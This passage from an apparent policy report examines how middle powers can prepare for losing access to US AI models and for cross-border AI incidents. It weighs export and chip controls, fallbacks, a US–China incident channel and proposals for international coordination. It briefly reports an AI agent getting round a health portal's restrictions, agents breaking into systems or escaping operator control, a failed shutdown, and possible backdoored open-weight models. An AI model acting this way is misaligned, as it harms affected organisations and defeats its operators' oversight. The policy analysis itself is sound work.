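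Being a US ally made no difference. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI ‘kill switch’ fears grow* reported. They were right about Fable 5 but not about Mythos 5.

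Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis disagrees, because Americans lost the models too and the government seemed content with that. He thinks officials used export controls, which distinguish between Americans and foreigners, because no other law let them act so quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production.

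His argument fits the first two weeks better than the last few days, when only American organisations had Mythos 5. But even if he is right about the motive, that should not reassure a foreign government. If export control is the fastest way for Washington to stop a dangerous model, foreign users will risk losing access whenever it wants to stop one, however friendly their governments are.

### Restricted access to Mythos

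Most governments had already been excluded from using a powerful model that spring. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, got access through a scheme called Project Glasswing, along with more than 40 unnamed organisations. US agencies and the UK AI Security Institute also had access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) argues that most decision-makers elsewhere were left without the data, tools or contacts to prepare for a crisis.

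They did have some public information. The British institute reported that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a network in three of ten attempts. A finance minister in a country without access could conclude from this that banks should repair their systems faster. But the minister could not use the model to check the country's own payment system and find out what to repair first.

After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the export order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

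Britain's early access to foreign models has also become less secure. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld the model from the British institute before release but gave it to comparable American bodies. It was reportedly the first major model the institute had missed. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so this one refusal may not be the start of a policy.

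American policy may stop developers from sharing AI models with foreign governments, but outsiders cannot tell because the US government has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the unknowns. Some restrictions don't involve a formal order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Private requests are harder for foreign governments to protest than published orders because they may never learn the terms.

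### Chip controls that reach through third countries

The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. On 19 November 2026 a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

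According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries. It therefore gives the US government a say in which customers a data centre in Malaysia, for example, can serve, even though neither the building nor the customer is American.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. An American cloud company expanding in Kuala Lumpur could therefore avoid a licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. This is a serious disadvantage for a government trying to build locally owned computing capacity.

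These countries had little warning of the details. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, and it took effect three days after BIS filed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

The controls can also be relaxed. In 2025 the United States required licences for Nvidia's H20 chips going to China and later reversed the decision, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. A government ordering chips for delivery in two years can't know which rules will apply when they arrive.

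### Preparing for a cut-off

Preparation starts with the list suggested earlier of essential services and the AI models they use. For each service, officials also need to know which other layers it depends on and how long it can safely go without AI. The entries below are invented.

| Use | What it depends on | Longest safe outage | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening payments for fraud | American model, bought directly | One hour | Older software and lower payment limits |
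| Sorting hospital referrals by urgency | American model inside a local company's software | One day | Nurses with a written protocol |
| Drafting letters to benefit claimants | American model, through a cloud company | Two weeks | Open-weight model on government servers |
| Finding flaws in government software | Restricted model, by agreement with the developer | A few weeks | A weaker model and more specialists |

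Ministries can survey their own systems, but regulators would probably have to make banks and hospitals do the same. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43 per cent of organisations said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. Firms with those priorities are unlikely to pay for a backup they may never use.

An organisation that loses access to an AI model can switch to an older model from the same company, a rival's model, a domestic one or an open-weight one. In June, the older model was enough. If a dispute cut off access to every American company, only domestic and open-weight models would be left.

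Open-weight models are the hardest to take away because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order like June's would not affect a copy already running on a hospital's own server.

The hospital has to test that copy before relying on it. Instructions written for one model often work less well with another, and the surrounding software may require answers in a particular format. The hospital could run last month's referrals through both models, have doctors compare the results, and then use the fallback for actual work on a quiet day. It would need to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

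Open-weight models also bring security risks. When someone finds a flaw, nobody can fix every copy remotely. The developer, or anyone who tampered with the files, could also have trained the model to behave harmfully in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running the model offline and with few permissions reduces these risks but rules out some uses.

A model's country of origin may also be a problem. Some of the open models closest to the frontier are Chinese. Hugging Face used one in July when American models refused to help, but a ministry might not accept one in a power company's control room. Governments should decide now which models they would accept, so that they don't find out during an outage that the only fallback they have tested is politically unacceptable.

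A contract protects a ministry better against a supplier's own decisions than against orders from the supplier's government. A ministry can negotiate notice before a model is retired, a limit on price rises, the right to keep an older version for a year, and priority when service returns. None of these clauses would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

Britain's failure to get an exemption in June suggests that governments cannot rely on goodwill without a written agreement. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that guarantee access and specify when either side may suspend it, plus reserved funding and alternative suppliers agreed in advance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some European researchers want large joint investments in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete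 and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

**Staff.** Staff are the only fallback that a foreign government cannot cut off, but they need practice working without AI. Tessari L'Allié told the committee that the education system should keep teaching people to do things themselves. A benefits office could process one day's claims without AI each quarter, which would also show which steps staff have forgotten.

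Keeping enough staff to cover an outage is expensive. The Canadian insurer in the earlier example saved $50 million a year by replacing 1,000 claims staff. Keeping 100 of them at $60,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 12 per cent of the saving. They could handle the most urgent claims, but the rest would have to wait.

### Domestic compute and its limits

A fallback model needs somewhere to run. Canada is spending more on this than most middle powers. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a $2 billion strategy launched in December 2024 includes up to $1 billion for public supercomputing:

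- $705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputer
- $95 million for a secure government facility
- $200 million for nearer-term additions to existing sites

Another $700 million is meant to encourage private investment, and $300 million helps businesses pay for computing time. The 2025 budget proposed $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but $800 million of that had already been set aside, so only about $126 million was new.

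This money is meant for researchers, companies and government departments in normal times. The machines it pays for could also serve as an emergency reserve if their terms of use let essential services take them over in a crisis. Adding that condition now would take almost no effort, but imposing it on users later would be much harder.

Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Suppose 50,000 health workers and officials each make 100 requests a day, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens. That is 10 billion tokens a day, or about 350,000 a second over eight hours. If a server with eight chips can produce 10,000 tokens a second and costs $500,000, the country would need 35 servers, which would cost about $17.5 million before power, buildings and staff. AI agents that work for hours would need much more computing power, but even ten times as many servers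 would cost a quarter as much as the Canadian supercomputer.

Building a rival to the leading American models is unrealistic on these budgets. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Canada's $705 million machine costs less than a thousandth of that. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven "gigafactories" and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors.

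Domestic ownership also doesn't remove the dependence on foreign chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. The French developer Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers. A "sovereign" data centre protects a country well against the sudden withdrawal of a model, because its chips would keep working. It offers much less protection in a long dispute, when the operator would struggle to get replacements, software updates and repairs.

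Brookings suggests that middle powers buy and store advanced chips together. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. If a chip is useful for five years and spends two of them in a warehouse, the buyer loses 40 per cent of its useful life. Buyers would do better to let others use the spare chips and keep the right to reclaim them. Slow procurement causes the same loss. Canada budgeted for new computing capacity in 2024, but as of June 2026 it had not yet built its supercomputer.

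Obsolescence matters less for a fallback than for research, because a server that can run a given open model today will still run it in 2030. That model would handle claimants' letters as well then as it does now. It may not be enough for cyber defence, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and an attacker may have a newer model. For cyber defence, a government would still depend on the foreign developers that decide who gets their best models, and on the governments that can overrule those developers.

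## Preparing for conflict and cooperation between states

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the frontier models that other countries rely on, and the American and Chinese governments each fear what the other country might build next. That fear could cause a crisis. If a government believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, it has a reason to sabotage or attack a rival that is about to build it. Once both sides expect sabotage, either could mistake an AI accident for an attack.

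### How a race could become a crisis

The idea of a decisive advantage depends on AI systems that do AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its systems make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. It might use that lead to break into the rival's military networks or to design weapons the rival can't counter.

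A real lead would probably be worth less. Research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas, so the gains might run out quickly, as Erdil expects. Rivals also catch up, as the developers of open-weight models have been doing. Armies would need years to build new weapons and learn to use them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

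Even some of the people most worried about the race expect the winner to have only a narrow lead. Kokotajlo and five colleagues predict this in AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, but they fear that a tiny group would still control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, which might be long enough to take power. So the disagreement is mostly about how much a few months' head start would matter, and no experiment can settle that beforehand. Leaders will act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could be as dangerous as a correct one.

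A government that feared falling behind in AI could steal the leader's models, corrupt its training data, cut the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. History suggests that governments prefer the covert options. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but in the end let China test its first bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced.

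Unlike Iraq and Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on their data centres might also delay them only until they rebuilt. An open strike therefore seems unlikely unless leaders thought they were about to lose everything. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, partly because the attacker can deny it.

An accident could look like an attack even if nobody believed in a decisive advantage. In June, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian health portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, investigators there could have traced the agent to an American company and reasonably suspected the American government. The US government might have been unable to explain what had happened, because OpenAI had no federal duty to report the incident to it.

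States have tolerated costly cyberattacks without going to war. WannaCry, the self-copying program that disrupted English hospitals in May 2017, cost roughly $8 billion worldwide, according to Chatham House. Seven months later the United States publicly blamed North Korea but did not use force. A misread AI incident would therefore be more likely to lead to sanctions or a ban on AI exports than to war. The risk of war would be greater if an AI agent got into military systems during an armed standoff, when commanders might have only hours to decide who had sent it.

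### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have begun to deal with the risk of misunderstanding. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that within a week, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

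The American and Chinese announcements used different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a channel for "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese government called them "AI incidents". An official who took the American term literally might think the channel excluded today's models.

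In November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments also expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no start date for the alert channel. Public statements also do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

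Whether a warning works depends on those details. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear command case before they realised the rocket was heading away from Russia. An AI alert could get lost in the same way unless each government names an office that is staffed at night and can reach military commanders.

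A first message could be short. The sender would need to identify the system, say when the incident began and whether it was still going on, describe what it was doing to stop it, and name someone to call. The other side would have reason to doubt the message, because a government that had launched an attack could also blame an escaped model. The sender could make its account more credible by attaching the network addresses the agent had used and logs that the victim could compare with its own. Engineers from both countries would have to agree on a format beforehand.

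Governments also can't use the channel to share information they don't have. OpenAI noticed the July attack later than Hugging Face did, so even with a fully staffed hotline, Washington could not have promptly told Beijing whose agents were responsible.

### Agreements drafted before they are needed

Other governments would need arrangements of their own, and an emergency leaves too little time to negotiate them from scratch. Chatham House therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" strategies, meaning treaties, protocols and amendments that officials draft before a crisis and keep ready. Drafting is easier to start because governments can take part before deciding who will pay for the agreement or enforce it.

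According to Chatham House, states should first settle the agreement's scope, main obligations and wording, and broadly how to deal with violations. The rest should come in modules that governments can match to the crisis they face. States should also be ready to use existing enforcement bodies.

Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cuts the use of HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The United States led the drafting, and a full text was ready years before enough governments would accept it. But no sudden disaster prompted the amendment, so it is weak evidence about emergencies.

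Chernobyl is a closer parallel. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about radioactive releases. They didn't help at first, because the Soviet Union kept quiet about the 1986 disaster for nearly three days. Five months after the accident, governments were signing a binding convention that drew on the guidelines.

An AI agreement could start with a duty to notify. A government might have 24 hours to warn others after learning that an AI system run from its territory was causing harm abroad. A module on biology could involve the World Health Organization, and one on finance could involve central banks. Some preparations need no treaty. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders.

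Governments also need shared terms for the severity of AI incidents, because China, California and the EU all classify them differently. An American official who used California's standard would not have alerted anyone abroad to the July breach. Agreeing on a full international severity scale could take years. In the meantime, governments could agree to send a warning whenever an AI system has escaped its operator's control and reached a network in another country.

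Experts then have to judge the evidence. Chatham House would base cross-border rapid-response teams in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together. That would work well among allies, but China is not a member, so the network would struggle to settle a dispute between China and the United States. Chatham House also sees value in voluntary exchanges between technical experts, which have produced some agreement on unacceptable AI risks despite national differences. Scientists who already know each other could at least tell their governments whether the other side's explanation makes technical sense.

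### What made the 2008 reforms last

A draft is useful only if governments adopt it and then keep to it. Chatham House finds that the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- All the major economies suffered at the same time.
- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed.
- Experts understood how the failures spread.
- A few officials had the authority to act quickly.

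Covid-19 was just as global, but governments argued about where it came from and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate them. The pandemic agreement that followed omits some important commitments and makes others non-binding.

The four conditions mostly explain why governments agreed to financial reforms. Chatham House adds that reforms last only if the main players still have an interest in them after the panic ends. It may also help if a rule applies automatically. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and any bank above a set threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, with no new political decision needed. Other reforms were easier to undo. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized American banks, and in 2023 one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed.

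Chatham House draws its lessons from only three crises, but the lessons suggest which AI emergencies would lead to cooperation. If a runaway model stopped payments in the United States, China and Europe on the same day, every major government would want a remedy, and central banks could lead the work. If someone used a Chinese model to attack an American city's water supply, governments would probably argue about blame, as they did over Covid-19. They might then accept only a joint investigation, so a draft agreement should let them adopt that part by itself.

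### Carney's technology stability board

Canada's main proposal is modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, told Bloomberg in September 2026 that a similar "technology stability board" would make sense, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

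The G20 created the FSB in 2009 to replace a weaker forum. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its charter gives it no legal power over them. Members first agree on what threatens the financial system. Specialist bodies such as the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, then draft the rules. Each country puts those rules into its own law, and members review one another's progress and publish the results. A country that falls behind is embarrassed in front of the others, and foreign regulators may trust its banks less.

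A technology board could similarly publish common severity terms, list the models whose failure would affect many countries, and have members review one another's AI crisis plans. If a review found that nobody in the Canadian government could reach OpenAI at night, the other members would know, which would give Canada a reason to fix the problem.

But bank regulators already had strong legal powers when the FSB began, while most governments have few over AI developers. A global bank also needs a licence in each country where it takes deposits, so dozens of regulators can enforce a shared standard, whereas most frontier AI developers answer mainly to the American or Chinese government. Auditors can check a bank's capital, but experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. The United States also helped to found the FSB, but in February Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House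 science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

The FSB is also better at setting standards than at handling emergencies. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list of the most important banks and had a plan for closing down in an orderly way. When the bank ran into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss government chose not to use the plan and instead arranged a sale to UBS under emergency law. A technology board would likewise be most useful before and after an AI emergency, while a working hotline would matter more during one.

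The proposal has attracted interest but few firm commitments. On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts by 22 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

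Carney and Xi met on 17 November and agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but Canada's account of the meeting mentions no coordinating body or timetable. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk". He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The Chinese official who chaired the preparatory talks had announced an "important consensus" on AI issues among APEC members, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

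That consensus did not extend to global rules. On 19 November Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By 3 December the board was still only a proposal, and Solomon was telling reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

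Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Because the G20 founded the FSB, this could give Carney another opening, but the United States is a member and could block a decision. Carney's more modest suggestion, sharing lessons from incidents, could start with the governments that are willing.

### The Paris declaration

Some governments have already made promises on incident sharing. At a meeting hosted by President Macron on 9 November 2026, six governments signed a declaration on AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan,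 Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, as Japan's Sakana AI was no longer included.

The United States did not sign Macron's Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The commitments vary in strength. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms that can shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They commit to information sharing and early warning in general, but on the details they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".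 The French safety group CeSIA objects that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

If an OpenAI agent broke into a Norwegian hospital's records, Norwegian ministers could hold the company to its public promise to share information, because Norway and OpenAI have both signed the declaration. But the declaration sets no deadline, lists no contacts and contains no penalty. The promised shutdown mechanism might not help much either, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. If the agent belonged to Google or a Chinese company, Norway would not even have a promise to rely on. The signatories could make the declaration much more useful by adding a list of emergency contacts and a deadline for the first call.

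### A binding deal to delay superintelligence

Hotlines and declarations make a race less dangerous, but AI Futures wants to stop it altogether. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, so countries can see what others are doing and enforce agreed limits. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly alongside them. The plan also deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction", which roughly means that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapsed.

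AI Futures recommends Plan A but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it as a detailed story because they think many AI policies seem plausible until someone tries to describe how they would succeed.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who takes part | Use on the first day of a cross-border incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Agreed, with no public start date | The two governments | Could carry a warning once it is staffed |
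| Paris declaration | Signed, with no penalties | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Supports a request for information |
| Technology stability board | Proposed | Undecided | Little, though it could settle severity terms beforehand |
| Plan A | Proposed | The US and China first, then other countries | Governments would already know what developers were working on |

Plan A reduces the motive for sabotage more than the other arrangements. A government that can see its rival's research, and knows the rival isn't about to pull far ahead, has less reason to attack. But inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, and the plan covers covert projects and verification in separate supplements. Publishing all research would help criminals as well as inspectors, and a model could escape from any of dozens of frontier companies. The threat to destroy chips might deter both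 sides from cheating, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

The deal in the scenario may also come too late. It is about three years away, and Christiano thinks a dangerous superintelligence could arrive within a year. AI Futures would like something like Plan A much sooner, because it is unsure how much time remains.

Trump's position makes such a treaty very unlikely for now. Chatham House's reasoning suggests drafting parts of it anyway, because a frightening incident could quickly change what governments will accept. It would be sensible to start with the rules for inspecting data centres, since any agreement to slow down would need them.

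### Objections to slowing down

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development and said companies would have to coordinate the slowdown. He asked the US government to loosen antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety. The chief executives of OpenAI and xAI backed his call to slow down.

Trump dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "Hoax". At the Washington summit that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That concern is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, since China could use the time to catch up. It is a weaker objection to a deal that binds both countries, if each can check whether the other is complying.

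France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said calls to slow down served the interests of American AI companies because the calls came from "those at the top of the class". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar point about Amodei's antitrust request. He called it a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Cohere trails those companies, so Gomez has his own interest in opposing a slowdown, but he is right that one run by the leading companies could protect their position. Plan A is less open to this objection because it lets other companies catch up.

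Gomez also objected to people who put a number on the risk of extinction, calling such figures a "gut vibe check". These figures, including Christiano's forecast, are personal judgements, and governments shouldn't treat them as measurements when deciding whether to halt an industry. But the case for a staffed hotline doesn't depend on them, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

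None of these objections has prevented agreement on incident warnings. Trump agreed to the alert channel with Xi, Lescure's government hosted the Paris meeting, and Gomez's company signed the declaration.

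## Whether smaller states can usefully prepare

The US and Chinese governments can each slow down their own AI companies. Most other governments have no frontier developer to restrain and little to offer in a treaty, so it is unclear whether an AI crisis plan would help them.

### The futility argument

The case against preparing has four parts. First, American and Chinese companies build the frontier models, so a smaller country cannot control when a dangerous one appears. Second, its laws don't bind those companies, so if Canada banned a capability, a model trained in Texas would still have it. Third, its defences would fail against a system far more capable than its defenders, because the system would find new flaws faster than engineers could repair old ones. Fourth, the country would have wasted money that could have paid for nurses.

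David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on an attack or accident. In March 2026 he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he expects AI to rival or outdo people in almost all important white-collar and decision-making jobs within roughly five to ten years. He argued that every country will then have to adopt AI as fast as it can or lose to those that do, so a government that protected accountants' jobs would lose the accounting firms. "No one can unilaterally do much to slow or soften the blow", he said.

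The argument is right about the worst outcome. If a superintelligence overpowered every government on Earth, a Canadian plan would not save Canada. But the money Canada had saved by not writing one wouldn't help either, so a finance minister can mostly leave that outcome out of the calculation. Preparation has to pay for itself in the cases where the shock is serious and the country survives it. It does so if

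p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of such a shock, L is the loss to an unprepared country, r is the share of that loss that preparation avoids, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose a plan costs $200 million, the shock would cost $20 billion, and preparation avoids a tenth of the loss. The plan then saves $2 billion if the shock comes, and is worth having if the chance is above 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a sceptic has to show that r is close to zero for every likely shock, which is much harder than showing it for the worst one.

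The calculation leaves out officials' time. A small government often has only a few dozen capable officials, and those who spend the year on backup plans can't spend it on diplomacy that might make the worst outcome less likely.

### Harm at home

A country can lose jobs and tax revenue to AI models built elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The Awareness Gap* that a middle power could also lose the jobs that are easiest to automate or move abroad without getting the cheaper goods and services that widespread adoption brings. The United States, he argues, gets new AI services by default.

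Smaller states can also use domestic law to prepare. A small country can't regulate a developer in California, but it can regulate the bank or hospital that uses the developer's model, where much of the damage would happen. For example, a regulator can require a bank to keep a way of screening payments without AI.

There is less agreement about how to prepare for job losses. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht warned governments against making it harder to dismiss people, because a country might hold unemployment at 5 per cent for another year or two, then face 15 per cent once its firms lost out to more automated competitors. Leicht wants workers to be able to move quickly into jobs that AI still does badly. If Duvenaud is right, those jobs will eventually run out too. Income support would be useful in both cases, so a government can prepare it without deciding who is right.

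### How long resilience helps

Preparation can help considerably against present threats. Britain's cyber agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Such practice will prevent a smaller share of attacks as attackers' models improve, and some measures will lose their value sooner than others.

A small state should fund manual fallbacks first, because they cover a wide range of lesser failures. Nurses with a written protocol can sort hospital referrals whether a criminal has hacked the AI model, the US government has withdrawn it or the vendor has gone bankrupt. Repairing software flaws, by contrast, requires keeping up with attackers, and a small country could fall behind within a few years. Manual fallbacks would not stop an engineered epidemic or a hostile superintelligence.

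### Pooling and brokering

Small states can share resources they can't afford alone. Chatham House proposes basing response teams in the network of AI safety institutes, which already includes Kenya as well as the EU, Britain and Japan.

Small states can share information about AI risks more easily than they can share emergency staff. If one institute finds that a new model can break into hospital networks, every state in the group can use the finding without repeating the work. Engineers can work in only one place at a time, and an AI shock could hit every member on the same day because they all use the same model. Members may also keep scarce resources for themselves, as Germany did in March 2020 when it banned exports of protective medical equipment while Italy, a fellow EU member, was short of it. A small state that relies on a shared response team should find out which members the team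 would help first.

Some smaller states could also help the great powers talk to each other. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private channels during an AI-related cyber crisis. In 2025 Singapore hosted researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of research priorities for AI safety called the Singapore Consensus. Canada also has a precedent from 1957, when the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, hosted the first of the conferences at which Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons.

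It is unclear how much the great powers need a smaller state to host their talks, since the United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel directly. A host would matter more if direct talks broke down, but both sides would have to accept it. Canada, an American ally that shares intelligence with Washington, would be a less obvious choice than Switzerland.

### Strategies for middle powers

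The strategies proposed for middle powers mostly aim to keep access to AI built elsewhere. On 13 May 2026, a month before the June withdrawal, Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective.

Leicht advises middle powers to buy enough compute to run crucial systems at home rather than race to build models. They should then concentrate on a bottleneck, something that stays scarce as intelligence becomes abundant. If AI proposed a hundred promising drugs a week, someone would still have to test and manufacture them, and a country that did this well could trade its factories' output for access to AI. His examples include chipmaking in Taiwan and the Netherlands, robotics in South Korea and Japan, and heavy industry in Germany. Leicht wants governments to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse.

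Even the Dutch monopoly on advanced chip-printing machines is hard to use as leverage, because ASML, which makes them, relies on American technology, including a laser division in the United States. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe also depends on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. If the Dutch government withheld machines or repairs to punish Washington, it could expect retaliation in all those areas. The June withdrawal affected Dutch users despite ASML's monopoly.

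A government could let an AI company build data centres on its territory in return for guaranteed use of the company's best models. The main thing it can offer the company is speed. According to a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), getting electricity to a site quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. A year's delay would cost a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life. Approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about four years on average, so many European governments would have little to offer.

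Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. It suggests that they host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States still refused, Forethought says they should be willing to turn to China, and even to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment.

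That threat would need to be believable. Taiwan makes the chips that both powers want, but it could hardly side with a government that claims its territory. Estonia relies on NATO for protection against Russia. Forethought's plan suits the few rich countries that have something Washington needs and do not urgently need American troops.

Chatham House describes four options for smaller states: specialise, align with one superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge between suppliers. The United Arab Emirates chose to align, using its money and energy to get American data centres and models on good terms. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will keep supplying, and the events of June showed how that bet can fail. Hedging means combining several countries' technology and keeping the ability to switch. It requires skilled buyers and engineers, and it can make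 every supplier suspicious.

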